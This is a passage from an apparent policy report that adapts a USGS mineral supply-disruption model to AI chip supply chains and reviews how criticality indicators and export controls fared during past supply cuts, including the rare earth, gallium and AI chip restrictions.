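### From a trade cut to a new price

The model covers more than 1,200 scenarios and 84 mineral commodities, some of which are different forms of the same mineral, such as mined and refined copper. In each scenario, one producing country cuts off one commodity to the United States for a whole year. The size of the cut, n, is the share of available supply that disappears:

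n = US net imports from the restricting country ÷ (those imports + production in the rest of the world)

The price then rises until extra output from other producers and lower use by buyers together make up for the loss. If p is the new price divided by the old one, the price equation is:

n = p^(supply elasticity) − p^(demand elasticity)

These are price elasticities, which measure the percentage change in the quantity supplied or demanded when the price rises by 1%. They differ from the elasticity of substitution, which compares two inputs.

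Suppose a cut removes 20% of supply, the supply elasticity is 0.2 and the demand elasticity is −0.3. The equation has no simple algebraic solution, so the analyst tries values of p until the two sides match. At p = 1.5, the right-hand side is 1.084 − 0.885 = 0.199, which is very close to 0.2, so the price rises by about 50%. Other producers add output worth about 8.5% of the original supply, so the quantity available falls by about 11.5% rather than 20%.

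This result depends on other producers having spare capacity. If they have none, buyers must absorb the whole cut, and the price equation becomes:

p = (1 − n)^(1 ÷ demand elasticity) = 0.8^(−3.33) = 2.10

The price slightly more than doubles. If other producers could add 5% of the original supply, the quantity would fall by 15% and the price would rise by 72%.

The next table applies the same 20% cut to gallium and to rhodium, a metal used in catalytic converters. The elasticities are those Nassar and colleagues use, but the cuts are illustrative. Only the second row assumes that other producers have no spare capacity.

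| Case | Supply elasticity | Demand elasticity | New price | Fall in quantity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 0.2 | −0.3 | 1.5 times the old price | 11.5% |
| Worked example, no spare capacity | 0.2 | −0.3 | 2.1 times | 20% |
| Gallium | 0.40 | −0.50 | 1.25 times | 10.6% |
| Rhodium | 0.04 | −0.09 | 4.9 times | 13.4% |

The rows with spare capacity have similar quantities but very different prices. Rhodium's price rises almost fivefold because neither producers nor users respond much to price.

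A published result for palladium provides a check on the equation. Nassar and colleagues estimate that losing Russian supplies would raise the price by 24% and reduce the quantity by about 5%. With that price rise and palladium's elasticities of 0.28 and −0.25, the equation gives an initial supply cut of about 11% and a final fall in quantity of 5.2%.

The analysts also assume that the restricting country prevents others from re-exporting its material to the United States, which makes the cut more severe. But they assume that producers elsewhere can redirect their output, so US buyers lose the same proportion of their supply as buyers in other countries.

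### From a shortage to lost output

The new price and quantity then go into a simulation of 402 US industries. It uses input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other industry and what it sells to final customers. A solver searches for the pattern of production that minimises:

Sum of (change in sales between industries)² + (change in final demand)² + (change in value added)²

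The reasoning is that businesses, households and governments will try to keep doing what they did before the disruption. They can't fully succeed, because industries can use only as much of the mineral as remains available, and none can produce beyond its capacity.

An older USGS model instead calculated the pattern that maximised GDP. Analysts had to set a minimum level of final demand for each industry, and the size of the estimated loss depended heavily on this largely arbitrary choice. The older model also treated an industry's whole output as dependent on the mineral. That is reasonable for copper in electronics, but most chips contain no gallium. Nassar and colleagues therefore split each affected industry into a part that uses the mineral and a part that doesn't. Lacking better data, they assume both parts buy the same mix of inputs and sell to the same mix of customers.

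For an industry that uses the mineral, the loss has two sources, lower output and a higher bill for the mineral:

New value added = old value added × (new output ÷ old output) − price rise × quantity of the mineral used

US producers of the mineral gain from the higher price, and the analysts subtract that gain from the total loss. For helium, the gain is slightly larger than the loss, so a foreign cut-off would add about $1 million to US GDP after weighting by probability. A national total like this can hide a serious problem for one industry, such as chipmaking.

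### What probability does to the ranking

The final step multiplies each loss by the probability of the cut and adds up the results for each mineral. The table shows the leading scenario for five minerals.

| Scenario | US loss if it happens | Probability | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa cuts off rhodium | $64.3 billion | 3.9% | $2.5 billion |
| Brazil cuts off niobium | $10.4 billion | 3.7% | $0.4 billion |
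| China cuts off samarium | $4.5 billion | 100% | $4.5 billion |
| Canada cuts off potash | $2.5 billion | 11% | $0.3 billion |
| China cuts off gallium | $1.4 billion | 100% | $1.4 billion |

The rhodium cut does 45 times as much damage as the gallium cut before weighting by probability, but less than twice as much after. If the probability of the rhodium cut were below 2.2%, its weighted loss would be smaller than gallium's. Ranking minerals only by the damage from their leading scenario would move niobium from tenth to second and potash from thirteenth to fourth, while gallium would drop from sixth to ninth.

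Nassar and colleagues set the probability at 100% for 17 minerals on which China had already announced a restriction or a ban. Most of the other probabilities come from the method in Ryter and Nassar (2026), *Estimating the probability of export restrictions to inform mineral criticality*. The method combines several machine-learning classifiers that use countries' past export barriers and positions in world trade. The classifiers' results differ considerably on which countries and commodities are most likely to face restrictions. The combined probabilities are particularly high for Indonesia, China, Tanzania and the United States.

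Canada's disruption probability for potash is almost three times South Africa's for rhodium, mainly because Canada has restricted mineral exports more often. It had bans, quotas or licensing requirements in eight of the years between 1989 and 2023, compared with four for South Africa. Russia's probability for palladium is only about 4%, despite recent political tensions, because Russia has rarely restricted mineral exports. But past policy is a weak guide to what a government would do in a new conflict.

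The weighting also uses the probability of one event and the damage from another. The analysts count a licensing requirement as a restriction when they estimate the probability, but they multiply that probability by the damage from a complete, year-long cut-off. A government that requires licences may still approve most exports, so the weighted losses are probably too high.

The analysts recommended listing every mineral with a weighted loss above $2 million. They chose this threshold after using a statistical procedure to divide the results into five groups at natural gaps. They also kept the 2022 rule on single domestic producers, but only zirconium needed it to qualify. The draft list had 54 minerals. USGS's *Final 2025 List of Critical Minerals* (2025) has 60, because the government added six, including uranium and phosphate, after consulting other departments and the public. The final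 list therefore depended on consultation as well as the model.

The recommended list largely overlaps with the 2022 list, although the model doesn't use the earlier scores for concentration and import reliance. Nassar and colleagues find this somewhat reassuring. But part of the overlap comes from the low threshold, which 59 of the 84 commodities exceed, so it doesn't show that the two methods would rank minerals in the same order.

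Results in dollars are easier to act on. Europium is on the list with a weighted loss of only $3.5 million, so a reserve that cost $10 million a year would not be worth buying on economic grounds alone. But the dollar figures are less certain than they look. In the 2024 version of the model, the estimated loss from a complete cutoff of Chinese gallium was $3.1 billion, with a range of $1.7 billion to $8.2 billion. The 2025 estimate of $1.4 billion is below that range, while the estimate for germanium doubled from $0.4 billion to $0.8 billion. The two versions use data from different years and separate out gallium-using production in different ways, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from changes in the markets.

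### Why a cheap input can still stop production

The results for gallium and rhodium also differ in the source of the loss. About 87% of gallium's weighted loss comes from users producing less, and 8% from users paying more for the metal. For rhodium, higher prices cost users about three times as much as lost output does.

Akimitsu explains this kind of difference with the input's *cost share*, the fraction of a product's unit cost that goes on that input:

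Cost share = input price × quantity used per unit of product ÷ unit cost of the product

For a small price change, the percentage rise in the product's cost equals the cost share times the percentage rise in the input's price. For a large change, this formula gives an upper limit, because the manufacturer may find ways to use less of the input.

Suppose, for illustration, that gallium makes up 0.1% of a chip's cost and memory makes up 30% of an accelerator's cost. If the price of gallium rose tenfold, the chip would cost at most 0.9% more. If the price of memory doubled, the accelerator could cost 30% more. As an input's share of the cost approaches zero, its price stops mattering and the only remaining risk is that it becomes unavailable. S&P Global quotes Nassar making a similar point, that losing minerals worth a fraction of a chip's value can cost the economy billions of dollars.

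Electricity is a partial exception. Akimitsu notes that it is the largest operating cost of running an AI model, so a higher electricity price raises operating costs noticeably. But electricity is still a small share of the total cost once hardware is included.

A small cost share also gives a chipmaker some protection, because it can afford to outbid almost anyone. Nassar and colleagues calculate the highest price an industry could pay before its entire value added disappeared:

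Maximum price = old price + value added ÷ quantity of the mineral used

If a chipmaker's value added were half of its sales and gallium cost it 0.1% of sales, it could pay about 500 times the old price for gallium. In a partial shortage, it would probably get its gallium, while makers of cheaper products went without. The chipmaker would be in serious trouble only if nobody could legally sell to it, or if nobody else made gallium of the purity it needed.

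The model can't show this kind of bidding between gallium users because it assigns all US gallium consumption to a single industry, semiconductors and related devices. That industry includes makers of LEDs and phone components as well as makers of the optical links used in AI data centres. The estimated loss could therefore be a poor guide to the effect on AI hardware.

### Replacing GDP with computing power

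The model needs two main changes to be useful for oversight. The first is to remove the probability of the cut. A US official needs to know how likely South Africa is to withhold rhodium, but a South African official deciding whether to withhold it needs the $64.3 billion figure rather than the probability-weighted $2.5 billion. An overseer also chooses whether to act, so it needs the *conditional effect*, meaning what would happen if it did.

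Allies might refuse to cooperate and smugglers might get around the controls, so an overseer should include these possibilities in the scenarios. For example, it could calculate the effect with and without Japan's participation, and with 5% or 20% of supplies leaking through.

The second change is to measure computing power instead of GDP. In a hypothetical example, a country has AI chips equivalent to 2 million NVIDIA H100s and expects to build the equivalent of another 2 million at a steady rate over the next year. A coalition stops selling it high-bandwidth memory. The country has a three-month stockpile of memory, and after that it can replace 20% of the lost supply.

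Computing power withheld = 2 million × 9/12 × 0.8 = 1.2 million H100 equivalents

Ignoring retirements, the country ends the year with 2.8 million H100 equivalents instead of 4 million, a reduction of 30%. Averaged over the year, the reduction is only 15%, because the gap doesn't begin until the stored memory runs out. The relevant figure depends on whether the coalition wants to limit a training run planned for this year or for later.

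The overseer also has to account for where the withheld memory goes. *How Vulnerable is India's Economy to Foreign Sanctions? (2026)* models deliberate restrictions by a chosen country. The restricting country keeps its factories, so the model redirects the unsold output to other buyers in proportion to what they bought before. If the target used to buy 10% of the world's memory, the other buyers would share all of the supply instead of 90% of it, which is 11% more. The target would fall behind, but the world would build as many accelerators as before. A coalition that wants less AI computing overall would have to limit production as well as restrict who can buy.

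For monitoring, the outcome is how much computing power the records would reveal. Suppose the world builds accelerators equal to 33 million H100s in a year, and a packaging company with 90% of the market reports every unit. The overseer could then account for about 29.7 million H100 equivalents. The unreported 3.3 million would still be almost twice what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. Reporting a sale doesn't reduce supply, so this calculation needs no elasticities unless customers switch to other companies to avoid being counted.

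Estimates of lost GDP would still help measure what a restriction costs the coalition and bystanders. If withholding 1.2 million H100 equivalents cost them $6 billion in lost output, the policy would cost $5,000 per H100 equivalent withheld. An overseer could compare that figure across inputs without deciding how many points of concentration are worth one point of traceability.

### The data a chip version would need

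The mineral model relies on official production statistics, customs records and detailed tables of what each industry uses, but the equivalent data for chips are much sparser.

| Data needed | Main difficulty for chips |
|---|---|
| Each supplier's output | Many figures are market-research estimates, and some cover only the leading firms |
| Spare capacity | It varies by plant, product and generation of technology |
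| Price elasticities | Products change so quickly that past prices may not be comparable |
| Inputs per accelerator | Each model uses a different amount of memory and packaging |
| Stocks of parts and finished chips | Companies hold most of the records |
| Final users | Customs records show where a shipment went, not who uses the chips |

Akimitsu reports, for instance, that five firms make 90% of silicon wafers, but doesn't give each firm's share. The largest could have anywhere from 18% to nearly 90% of the market. An analyst would need to know its actual share to calculate the effect of losing it.

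Copying the mineral model's methods for filling data gaps could also cause large errors. When Nassar and colleagues lack capacity data for a country, they divide its highest output in the past five years by 0.8. They also assume that producers need six months to reach full capacity. If an analyst did the same for TSMC, the company would appear able to produce 25% more than in its best recent year, although it has recently been running at or above full capacity. The model would greatly underestimate the effect of losing another supplier.

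Existing global models are too coarse to fill the gap. *Estimating the cascading global impacts of gas disruptions in Qatar (2026)* uses trade data for 163 countries but divides each economy into only 65 sectors. It assumes that every industry needs its inputs in fixed proportions, which suits accelerators well, but it treats products from the same sector in different countries as interchangeable. Ordinary memory chips could therefore replace high-bandwidth memory in the model if both were in the same sector.

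An analyst could avoid some of these problems by modelling only the accelerator supply chain and counting physical units. That would take far less data than modelling the whole economy, though most of the data would have to come from the companies in the chain.

### Where the model breaks down

The price equation works poorly for very concentrated inputs. With a demand elasticity of −0.3 and no spare capacity, losing 90% of supply would make the price more than 2,000 times as high, and TSMC's share of advanced packaging is about 90%. Nassar and colleagues had a similar problem with Chinese supplies of four rare earths and had to cap the price. If an input's only supplier stopped selling, the equation would give no finite price. Nassar and colleagues found no mineral with a single supplier, but EUV scanners have only one. For such inputs, an overseer learns more from counting the units that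 buyers would lose than from estimating a price.

The mineral model also simulates only one country cutting off supplies at a time. South Africa and Russia can each partly replace the other's palladium, so Nassar and colleagues estimate a loss of about $1 billion if either one stops supplying it. They did not model both stopping together, but expect the loss would be much larger. This omission matters more for compute governance, which usually involves several governments. If only South Korea withheld high-bandwidth memory, a buyer could still get it from the American company Micron, but if the United States joined in, the buyer would lose all three main suppliers. An overseer should therefore model coalitions, including what happens when one member leaves.

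The losses from cutting off several inputs at once don't always add up. The 2024 gallium study estimated losses of $3.1 billion for gallium, $0.4 billion for germanium and $3.4 billion for both. These almost add up because the study assumed that manufacturers use the two metals in different products. But accelerators need both memory and packaging. If a country can't build any accelerators because it has no memory, losing packaging as well won't reduce its output further. The second restriction would be useful mainly if the first one failed.

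The one-year horizon would also miss most of the effect of denying new EUV scanners. A version of the model for compute would have to update factories, stocks and installed chips each year, and allow the target to build replacements. Its results for later years would be less reliable, because the elasticities that Nassar and colleagues use describe how markets respond within about a year.

Evasion could undermine the results even within that year. Nassar and colleagues assume that the restricting country can stop resales through other countries, but they mention reports that traders are already getting around China's antimony controls. The same assumption would be risky for chips. In the example above, if smugglers delivered 10% of the memory that the country would normally have used after its stocks ran out, the computing power withheld would fall from 1.2 million H100 equivalents to 1.05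 million. The extra 150,000 could be enough for a large training run.

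## How the indicators fared when supplies were actually cut

Past supply cuts can be used to test both criticality scores and disruption models. The few researchers who have compared scores with later events found that the scores identified some of the right materials but gave little idea of when disruptions would happen or how much harm they would do.

### Testing scores against past shortages

The US National Science and Technology Council developed a screening tool to warn officials about materials that might become critical. The tool combines three indicators, which are supply risk, growth in production, and market dynamics (how much the price swings), and flags a material when its combined score passes 0.335. In *Validation of the Interagency Screening Tool for Critical Materials*, a student project for the US Department of Energy, O'Shea, Sansoucy and colleagues (2016) picked seven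 materials whose markets had behaved abnormally and checked when the tool would have flagged them.

| Material | Abnormal years | Years in which the tool flagged it |
|---|---|---|
| Palladium | 1999–2001 | 1996–2006 |
| Tungsten | 2004 onwards | 1999–2002, 2004–2009, 2011–2013 |
| Tantalum | 2000–2001 | 2000–2005 |
| Rare earths | 2006–2013 | 2001–2003, 2005–2013 |
| Tin | 2007–2010 | Never |
| Nickel | 2006–2008 | Never |
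| Tellurium | 2008–2011 | Never |

The tool identified four of the seven and did better with specialised metals than with common ones such as tin and nickel. But it may have given less warning than the table suggests. It flagged tantalum only in the year its trouble started. Elsewhere in the same study, the flags for palladium and the rare earths start in 1999 and 2006, also the years their troubles began. If those dates are right, the tool gave early warning only for tungsten.

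O'Shea and colleagues blame much of the delay on the market dynamics indicator, because prices rarely swing until a shortage has begun. When they removed it, some warnings came earlier. But the tool then flagged tungsten and the rare earths every year from 1996 to 2013, so an official couldn't have used those warnings to decide when to act.

The test also could not measure false alarms, because the students chose only materials that had experienced supply problems. A tool that flagged every material every year would have scored seven out of seven. The students then adjusted the weights and time periods until the tool performed better on these seven cases, so only new cases could show whether the adjusted version is an improvement.

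The causes of past disruptions are a further reason for caution. *Adopting an objective approach to criticality assessment* (Hatayama and Tahara, 2018) sorted 448 supply disruptions in 22 metals into 19 types of cause. Accidents, strikes, falls in metal prices, natural disasters and policy disputes were the most common. A buyer has reason to worry about all of these, but an overseer can learn little from a mine accident about whether a government could withhold an input on purpose.

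### Does concentration predict prices?

The most thorough test of the HHI covers 33 metals from 1995 to 2021. In *Evaluating criticality of strategic metals*, Bucciarelli, Hache and Mignon (2024) assumed that a metal's price partly reflects its criticality and measured how the price moved when mine production became more or less concentrated by country. They controlled for oil prices, the dollar's exchange rate, US manufacturing and trade sales, interest rates and stock-market volatility.

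Their three simpler models found no significant effect of concentration. The fourth separated markets by how concentrated they were and by how much the index had changed that year:

| HHI | Change in the HHI that year | Effect on price of a 1% rise in the HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2,700 | Less than 10% | −0.75% |
| Below 2,700 | 10% or more | +0.20% |
| 2,700 or above | Less than 10% | −0.05% |
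| 2,700 or above | 10% or more | −0.06% |

For instance, the model predicts a price rise of about 4% if the index rises by 20% in a market with many producing countries, but only about 1.2% if the index falls by 20% in a concentrated market. Bucciarelli and colleagues found no clear threshold between safe and risky markets, and warn that assessors who rely on one may underestimate the risk in markets that look diversified. They suggest that dominant producers keep prices stable, as OPEC tries to do for oil.

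There are two reasons not to read too much into these numbers. The researchers tried many thresholds and kept 2,700 because it gave the most statistically significant results, which makes a chance finding more likely. They also argue that prices have little effect on concentration in the short run because a new mine takes many years to open, yet they explain the first row of the table by such an effect, saying that high gold prices encourage small producers to dig more.

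A more basic problem is that the index can fall during a shortage. Suppose one country produces 90 tonnes of a metal and another produces 10, for an HHI of 8,200. If the larger producer halves its output, world supply drops by 45%, but the HHI falls to about 7,000. Antimony followed a similar pattern. China produced 91% of the world's supply in 2008, and its government curtailed mining in 2010 over pollution and safety. The price surged in 2011 while the index was falling. An assessor who mistook the drop for diversification would have lowered antimony's risk score during a supply cut.

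An export ban might not change the HHI, because metal barred from export still counts as production. So the study is good evidence against using the HHI to forecast prices, but weak evidence about whether a dominant producer could refuse to sell.

In *Measuring Criticality of Raw Materials*, Mayer and Gleich (2015) ran regressions on 40 years of data for 42 elements, using nine possible drivers of criticality. They propose scaling criticality to the present value of what users will spend on a material and to its future price swings. That would suit an investor or a large buyer, but it would give a low score to most of the cheap inputs that chipmakers can't do without.

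### Rare earths in 2010

The indicators did best on rare earths. The National Research Council placed them in or near its critical zone in 2008, two years before the supply crisis. China's share of mine production reached 97.7% in 2010, according to Bucciarelli and colleagues. That year China tightened its export limits, and shipments to Japan stalled during a dispute over Japan's arrest of a Chinese fishing captain.

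Prices surged outside China. In the inflation-adjusted series that Bucciarelli and colleagues use, rare earth prices more than tripled in the year of their steepest rise, and their largest one-year fall was 57%. High prices drew investment into mines outside China, and the mining HHI fell by about 550 points a year from its 2010 peak. Part of that decline came from production cuts China made to reduce pollution.

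Japan found other suppliers and substitutes, which is the usual evidence that a supply cut undermines itself. But Bromley and colleagues also treat rare earths as a warning that new suppliers can collapse once the restricting country sells freely again. Molycorp, which had reopened the main American rare earth mine, went bankrupt in 2015. Refining diversified much less than mining did. Akimitsu still gives refining a concentration index of at least 8,100, so an assessor who looked only at mines would have thought supply much safer by 2021 than it was.

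### Neon and helium

The EU's supply risk score for neon was 0.7, well below the threshold. The European Commission published the score in 2023 but based it mostly on data from 2016 to 2020, so it serves as a pre-war forecast. Chipmakers need purified neon for the lasers in DUV scanners, and two Ukrainian companies, Ingas and Cryoin, made about half the world's supply of that grade. Both stopped production after Russia invaded in 2022.

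Neon prices rose many times over, but no major chipmaker is known to have halted production for lack of neon. Chipmakers had built up stocks and found additional suppliers after an earlier price spike, which followed Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014. Companies in China and South Korea also expanded their neon output.

The EU score therefore did not reflect the risk of a cut, although its low rating roughly matched the damage. The error arose largely because the market was defined to include neon of every grade, which gave Ukraine only 14% of EU supply. For chip-grade neon, Ukraine's share alone would have contributed about 2,500 points to the HHI. Stocks kept the damage small, but the EU formula has no term for them.

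Helium supplies were also cut unexpectedly in 2017. Saudi Arabia closed the land border that Qatar's helium containers had to cross, and Qatar, which produced more than a quarter of the world's supply, shut both of its helium plants. It restarted them within weeks, once shippers had found another route. A governance score for Qatar could not have captured this risk, because the risk came from a neighbouring country. The indirect dependency layer of Bromley and colleagues' rubric would have been more useful, since it covers blockades and coercion by third countries.

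### Gallium and germanium from 2023

China began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium in August 2023, a few months after the EU published new risk scores for both. Germanium's score was three times gallium's in 2020 but half of gallium's in 2023. The EU list correctly included both metals, but the order of their scores did not help predict what China would do, because it restricted both at once.

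The EU did less well on indium. It dropped indium from its list in 2023, and China introduced export licences for it in February 2025.

China tightened its gallium controls by banning exports to the United States in December 2024, restricting extraction technology in January 2025 and stepping up enforcement against smuggling that May. Bromley and colleagues estimate that gallium's price outside China rose by 150% or more. None of this would have changed the EU score much, because the formula leaves out licences and the ban applied only to American buyers.

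The US Geological Survey's model uses a demand elasticity of −0.5 for gallium. As an illustration, at 2.5 times the old price, users would be expected to buy about 37% less (1 − 2.5^−0.5) over a single year of adjustment. A fall that large should have been noticeable.

Yet Bromley and colleagues found no public evidence that the controls had halted production of military equipment that uses gallium nitride, even after almost three years. They conclude that the market adapted better than concentration figures would predict, and rate gallium's criticality as medium overall but "trending higher". They give four reasons why users coped:

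- Traders moved gallium through other countries.
- Japan had its own production.
- Companies had private stocks.
- Chipmakers earned enough on each chip to pay much more for the metal.

Defence contractors have good reasons to keep shortages quiet, so a lack of public evidence is only moderately reassuring. Some of these buffers are also temporary. The trade routes through other countries are closing, and producers outside China have 30% to 50% higher costs. China controls about 90% of the special resin used to extract gallium, so even a new plant in an allied country might depend on a Chinese supplier. Stockpiling is also harder than gallium's low price suggests. Bromley and colleagues put the metal's shelf life at about a year, so the owner of a reserve has to keep replacing it.

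Gallium is a discouraging example for an overseer. China controlled nearly all of the supply, lost almost nothing by withholding it and enforced its rules with increasing care, but caused no visible stoppage in the industry that mattered most to its rival.

### Rare earths again in 2025

China's next cut did stop factories. In April 2025 it began requiring licences to export seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, which manufacturers add to high-performance magnets. Carmakers held few magnets in stock and had no quick replacement. Ford closed its Explorer plant in Chicago for a week in May because it had run out of magnets.

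Gallium and rare earth refining are both highly concentrated in China, so the HHI does little to explain why one cut closed factories and the other apparently did not. Stocks, resale through other countries and the time needed to redesign a product explain the difference better, but all three are hard to find in public statistics.

In October 2025 China extended its controls to five more rare earths. It also claimed authority over products made abroad with Chinese rare earths, much as the United States does with foreign products that contain American chip technology. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in South Korea later that month, China suspended the October rules and its ban on gallium and germanium exports to the United States for about a year.

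Those suspensions were due to expire in November 2026. China renewed both, but only for two months.

| Chinese measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Licences for gallium and germanium (2023) | In force |
| Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States (2024) | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| Ban on exports to US military users (2024) | In force |
| Licences for seven rare earths (April 2025) | In force |
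| Licences for five more rare earths and for some foreign products (October 2025) | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) gives the new end date for the suspension of gallium and germanium controls, and Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) lists which rare earth rules remain in force. The wider trade truce between China and the United States also expires on 10 January. In Alaska Native News' *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund says that China has paused measures aimed at the United States but has not dismantled its export control system. The article also reports that Washington announced plans in late November for a 20% tariff on China.

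Bromley and colleagues listed five events that would justify raising gallium's rating to high. One was an expiry without renewal, which hasn't happened. Others include an extension of the controls to gallium wafers and manufactured products, and reports from defence contractors of delays caused by gallium shortages.

Some researchers doubt that such controls are effective weapons. IFPEN (2025), a French energy research institute, cites Pascale Massot's view that the many interdependencies in metal supply chains make those chains hard to use for political ends. The gallium case fits that view fairly well, but the magnet case fits it badly, because the shortage caused damage within weeks and became part of the bargaining between the US and China.

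### Export controls on AI chips

The United States and its allies have used chokepoints against China to limit AI computing there. The Netherlands acted first, refusing in 2019 to license exports of EUV scanners to China. The main American controls began in October 2022, and the US government has had to rewrite them several times as companies adapted.

| Date | Control | How companies responded |
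|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | US licences for the fastest AI chips and for advanced chipmaking tools | NVIDIA designed the A800 and H800, which fell just outside the limits |
| July–September 2023 | Japanese and Dutch licences for more chipmaking tools, including advanced DUV scanners | Chinese chipmakers bought large numbers of scanners |
| October 2023 | Broader US limits, which covered the A800 and H800 | NVIDIA designed the H20 |
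| December 2024 | US controls on high-bandwidth memory | Chinese companies had already built up stocks |
| April 2025 | US licences for the H20 | The US government agreed to let sales resume that summer |
| December 2025 | US decision to allow sales of the more powerful H200 | Regulatory uncertainty still held up sales in March 2026 |

The first two rewrites involved problems much like those of combining indicators. A rule that requires a high score on every indicator is easy to escape, because a manufacturer has to lower only one of them. The October 2022 rule covered a chip only if it exceeded limits on both computing speed and the speed at which it exchanged data with other chips. NVIDIA could avoid the rule by slowing the H800's connections while leaving its computing speed almost unchanged. The Chinese company DeepSeek later trained its V3 model on about 2,000 of these chips.

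In October 2023 the US government dropped the limit on connections and relied on computing speed, both in total and relative to the size of the chip. This time the rule left out memory speed, which matters most for running a finished model. NVIDIA's next design, the H20, was much slower at calculation but had fast memory.

### Which controls limited China most

The controls on lithography have probably had the largest lasting effect. Without EUV scanners, Chinese factories depend on the slower and costlier DUV process, and the American government estimated that Huawei made few AI chips in 2025. Denying China the scanners also made the other controls more effective, because with them Chinese factories could have made replacements for many of the NVIDIA chips that later controls blocked.

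High-bandwidth memory may have become the tighter limit since then, because China has no leading supplier. Chinese companies had stockpiled it before December 2024, which delayed the effect but could not replace a continuing supply. The Center for a New American Security still found China severely short of chips in May 2026.

The controls on finished accelerators worked faster but leaked more. NVIDIA redesigned its chips twice, smugglers moved others through third countries, and TSMC made processors for a Chinese customer, Sophgo, before discovering in 2024 that a matching chip was in a Huawei product. Even so, Epoch AI estimates that only about 10% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 ended up in China, which is hard to explain without the controls, given the size of China's technology industry.

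That 10% doesn't measure the controls' effect, because nobody knows how many chips Chinese companies would have bought in a free market. In 2025 Chinese officials also discouraged companies from buying the H20, so Beijing's own policy accounts for some of the missing imports.

People close to the industry give different accounts of what the controls achieved. Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's head, called them a failure in May 2025 and argued that they had pushed Chinese companies to develop their own chips. NVIDIA loses sales because of the controls, so he has an obvious interest in the question. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's main problem was access to advanced chips, not money. The two statements are compatible, because a restriction can slow a country's AI companies for several years and also give its chipmakers a protected market in which to improve.

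### Whether the indicators would have found these inputs in advance

Concentration figures would have put all of these inputs on a list of candidates. Akimitsu's scores are high for scanners, memory and accelerators, but they date from 2026, after years of controls, so they can't serve as a forecast.

Khan's 2021 study comes closer to a real test because it appeared more than a year before the October 2022 rules. Khan identified EUV scanners as a chokepoint but expected a restriction on EUV alone to have a limited effect, and SMIC's production of 7-nanometre chips without EUV bore this out. Khan based this expectation on which older machines could do the same job and how long a Chinese replacement would take, neither of which a concentration index measures.

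Irreplaceability also explains the order of the results better than concentration does. EUV scanners have remained a useful chokepoint for seven years because no rival machine has reached the market. Accelerators were as concentrated as many of the inputs used to make them, but NVIDIA could redesign them faster than officials could revise the rule. An indicator of how easily a supplier can redesign an input to escape a restriction would have shown this difference. None of the minerals methods has one, probably because an element such as gallium can't be redesigned.

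Chip-design software is the clearest failure of the standard indicators. Chinese chip designers depend heavily on the American companies that dominate the market. In May 2025, during the dispute over rare earths, the United States told the three main vendors to stop selling to China without a licence. It withdrew the order in early July as part of a deal in which China would release more rare earths. The restriction lasted about six weeks, too short to show how well Chinese engineers could have managed without new software. The software's high scores for concentration and irreplaceability were correct, but they did not account for China's control of rare earths, which it could use to close car factories sooner than the loss of software would stop chip design.
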